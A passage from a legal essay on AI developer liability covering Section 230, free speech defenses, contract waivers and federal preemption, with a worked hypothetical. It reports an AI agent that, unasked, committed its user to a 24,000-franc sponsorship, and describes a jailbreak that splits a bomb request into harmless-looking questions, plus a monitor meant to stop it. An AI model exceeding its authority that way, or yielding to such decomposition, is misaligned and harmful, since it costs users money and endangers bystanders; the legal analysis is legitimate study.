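One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). His instructions covered arranging meetings but not spending that money, which the agent's log makes fairly easy to see. A log would be less helpful for a companion chatbot, whose user may have no task in mind for it to depart from. Logs also don't show what the developer knew, so Yao's scheme could help a court divide responsibility but not determine whether the developer was careless or reckless. Yao would judge developers partly by whether their systems confirm important steps with the user and keep adequate logs.

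### Section 230 and the design of a product

Section 230 bars a claim if three conditions hold. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information. And that information must come from "another information content provider", a term covering anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The statute does not limit federal criminal law or most intellectual property claims, but it overrides inconsistent state law. OpenAI might therefore invoke it against a prosecution by Florida but not one by the US Justice Department.

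A higher grade of fault does not remove Section 230's protection. Two boys sued X, alleging that it had refused to remove sexual videos of them made when they were 13. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claim that X had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, but not their claims about negligence and a defective system for reporting abuse (Berg, 2025, *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*). Whether Section 230 applies depends on which duty the plaintiff says the company broke.

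The leading case on that distinction is the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and some users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at well over that speed, and the parents of two of them sued. The court held that their claim treated Snap as the maker of a badly designed product, and that its duty to design a safe one did not depend on its role as a publisher. The parents could not have sued over other people's videos of dangerous driving, as EFF, a digital rights group, emphasizes. The claim survived another motion to dismiss in 2022, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?* (2022). Judge Kuhl drew a similar line when she upheld the verdict in *K.G.M.*

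### *Anderson v. TikTok* and the decisions against it

Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify because the company chooses what to show, but users make it. TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encourages people to choke themselves, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. In August 2024 the Third Circuit let her mother's case proceed. Judge Shwartz, writing for the court, relied on a recent Supreme Court decision that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. She reasoned that if the selection is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech (quoted in TeachPrivacy).

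EFF argues that the two protections can coexist and that every other federal appeals court has protected editorial choices under Section 230. The Fourth Circuit did so in 2025, in a suit claiming that Facebook had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. A New York appeals court did the same that July in a case over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting, and warned of practically unlimited liability, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). That case has since gone to New York's highest court, and the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) records a brief filed there on July 31. But some Ninth Circuit judges sided with *Anderson* in April 2026, according to AEI.

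EFF has the better reading of the statute. A newspaper editor expresses a view by choosing which letters to print, but somebody else still wrote the letters. A chatbot's developer cannot so easily attribute the words to someone else, because nobody else wrote the chatbot's answer.

### Whether a chatbot's answer comes from "another"

In March 2026, a month before his ruling in *Lyons*, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. Investors had lost money on a worthless Chinese stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had used Meta's own AI tool to write and illustrate the ads. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes Seeborg's account of an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about earning 10% a week, and the tool added the line "Tired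 of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg wrote that the swindlers may have supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Meta was protected from liability for promoting fraudulent ads that others had written, but not for helping to write them.

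By this reasoning, Section 230 would rarely protect a chatbot's developer. It might still apply when a model repeats a web page word for word or corrects the spelling in a user's defamatory letter. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, argues for wider protection, drawing an analogy to cases about neutral tools that work the same way for lawful and unlawful users. That argument is reasonable for a search function that lists links but seems weak for a model that answers a vague question with sentences the user never suggested.

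Developers have seldom tested Section 230 as a defense. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not invoked it in *Garcia*, and Quinn Emanuel finds that most early suits over conversational AI centered on other issues. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes a judge applying ordinary defamation rules and does not mention Section 230.

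*Bouck* could also lower the degree of fault that some plaintiffs must prove. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that a company accused of helping someone else's false advertising must have known about it, but one that created the false ad can be directly liable under federal advertising law without knowledge or intent. Seeborg was also generous to the plaintiffs on knowledge, writing that a jury could infer that Meta actually knew of the fraud because such absurd ads had passed its review, even if only software had reviewed them. Goldman objects in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that Seeborg skipped the difficult question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The objection is sound, because employees learn no more from a purely automated review than from an alert that nobody opened.

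In June, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under a federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. The investors overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta had written the false statements, but the same argument brought their case within this law.

Section 230 can still defeat a claim about a company's own words. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed, with permission to amend, a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Outsiders had made the fraudulent apps, so a developer that falsely advertised its own model as safe would have a weaker defense.

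Even a company with a good Section 230 defense may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses on the issue at the start usually cannot appeal until the case ends. Techdirt argues that this guts the law because its main value was to end bad cases cheaply, and quotes the statute's phrase "no cause of action may be brought". An AI developer may therefore have to hand over its test results and internal messages before an appeals court considers whether the suit was allowed.

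### Free speech

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together count as expression. The case later settled, leaving the issue open.

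The free-speech group FIRE argued the opposite in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). There is a good case for its view, because people read chatbots' answers for ideas and information, and developers shape those answers through many deliberate choices. If the output had no protection, a state could order every chatbot to praise the governor. The objection is that no person chose or even saw the particular words, but that is a better reason to doubt the developer's right to speak than the user's right to read.

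Treating a model's output as speech would not make its developer immune. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station after teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey for its contest killed another driver. The court held that a foreseeable injury is not excused just because words caused it. But in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), where a 14-year-old had died copying a dangerous sexual practice described in a magazine article, a federal appeals court threw out the verdict against the magazine because the article did not urge anyone to try it.

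A developer's grade of fault can decide whether the First Amendment protects it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers. The publisher conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book, and the court held that the First Amendment did not protect it from a claim of aiding the murders. A developer that merely suspected misuse has a much stronger defense. Plaintiffs can respond that they are suing over a missing age check or monitor, not an idea, which is an argument the plaintiffs in *Rice* did not need. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on that argument as of early December 2026.

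Laws that require safeguards raise the same issue more directly. If chatbot output is speech, a law forbidding a model to discuss a subject would have to meet a very high standard. A law requiring developers to tell users they are talking to an AI, or to limit the length of a child's session, would be easier to defend. xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against tools that undress people in photos. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) considers the law too broad, but the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block California's limits on algorithmic feeds for children, ruling that algorithms that predict what will interest a user are not protected speech. A chatbot composes sentences, so its developer has a stronger claim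 to protection than the owner of a feed.

### Contract terms

A disclaimer can serve as a warning, as in *Walters*, or as a waiver of the right to sue. A waiver may not protect a developer whose fault is serious. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that a waiver cannot excuse future gross negligence, and a California statute voids contracts that excuse fraud or willful injury.

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, usually without a jury or a class action. It does not excuse the developer, but it applies even if the developer was reckless. It binds only people who agreed to it, which excludes bystanders who never used the product, and minors can often withdraw from a contract. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to enforce xAI's requirement that users sue in Texas, because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the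 terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The same flaw could make an arbitration clause unenforceable.

The economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm, depends more on the kind of fault. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg let a negligence claim proceed because Meta's contract with its users did not cover its conduct. That reasoning is doubtful, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, because California applied the rule to neighbors of a gas leak who had no contract with the gas company. This objection seems justified. A plaintiff with evidence of deliberate concealment would do better to claim fraud. In 2024, the California Supreme Court allowed fraud claims even between parties to a contract, if the fraud broke a duty independent of that contract.

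### Federal law that overrides state law

Nearly all of these claims arise under state law, which Congress can override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state law, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (January 2026) concludes that the order leaves companies exposed to ordinary lawsuits. States have continued to legislate, as California did on children's safety in September 2026.

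Whether a future federal override of state AI law would bar injury suits against developers would depend on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred negligence and strict liability suits. Regulators had approved those devices before sale, whereas no federal agency generally approves AI models before release. Congress could instead override state AI statutes and expressly preserve injury suits. If Congress did bar those suits, even a plaintiff who could prove recklessness could not sue unless Congress made an exception.

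### One case through all the defenses

Suppose testers find that a chatbot will explain how to build a small bomb if a user splits the request into innocent-looking questions. An engineer builds a monitor that reads whole conversations and stops 70% of these attempts. Using it would delay the launch by a week. The executive in charge reads the results, accepts that somebody will probably be hurt, and launches without the monitor. A user spends an evening rewording his questions until the remaining safeguards fail, then sets off a bomb that injures a passerby, who sues the developer in California.

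Her recklessness evidence is excellent, but causation could still defeat her. If there was a 40% chance that he would have found the instructions elsewhere, the monitor had only a 42% chance of preventing the injury (0.7 × 0.6). Evidence about this particular user can change the result:

| Her evidence | Monitor stops him | He finds no other source | Injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 70% | 60% | 42% |
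| His search history shows that he failed elsewhere | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| The same, and the monitor stops a replay of his conversation | Almost 100% | 90% | About 90% |

She needs more than 50%, so her lawyers should demand the conversation and a copy of the unused monitor before anything else.

The user's crime and jailbreak probably do not break the causal chain, since the monitor's purpose was to stop people like him. AB 316 prevents the developer from blaming the model, but the developer can still blame the user. Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the user and 30% to the developer, and awards $2 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $3 million for pain. In California, a defendant may have to pay all of the financial losses but only its own share of the damages for pain. If the user has no money, the developer owes $2 million plus 30% of $3 million, or $2.9 million.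 The plaintiff could also seek punitive damages, because someone who apparently sets company policy knew the danger was probable.

Section 230 should not protect the developer, because its model wrote the instructions. The developer would have a better argument if the user had pasted in a manual and asked the model to translate it. The terms of service do not bind the claimant, and the executive order does not affect her claim.

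The First Amendment is the least predictable defense. The executive was reckless but did not want anyone to build a bomb, so the plaintiff could not rely on *Rice* alone. She would do better to sue over the missing monitor, because a monitor could have alerted a human reviewer without changing what the chatbot was allowed to say to anyone else.
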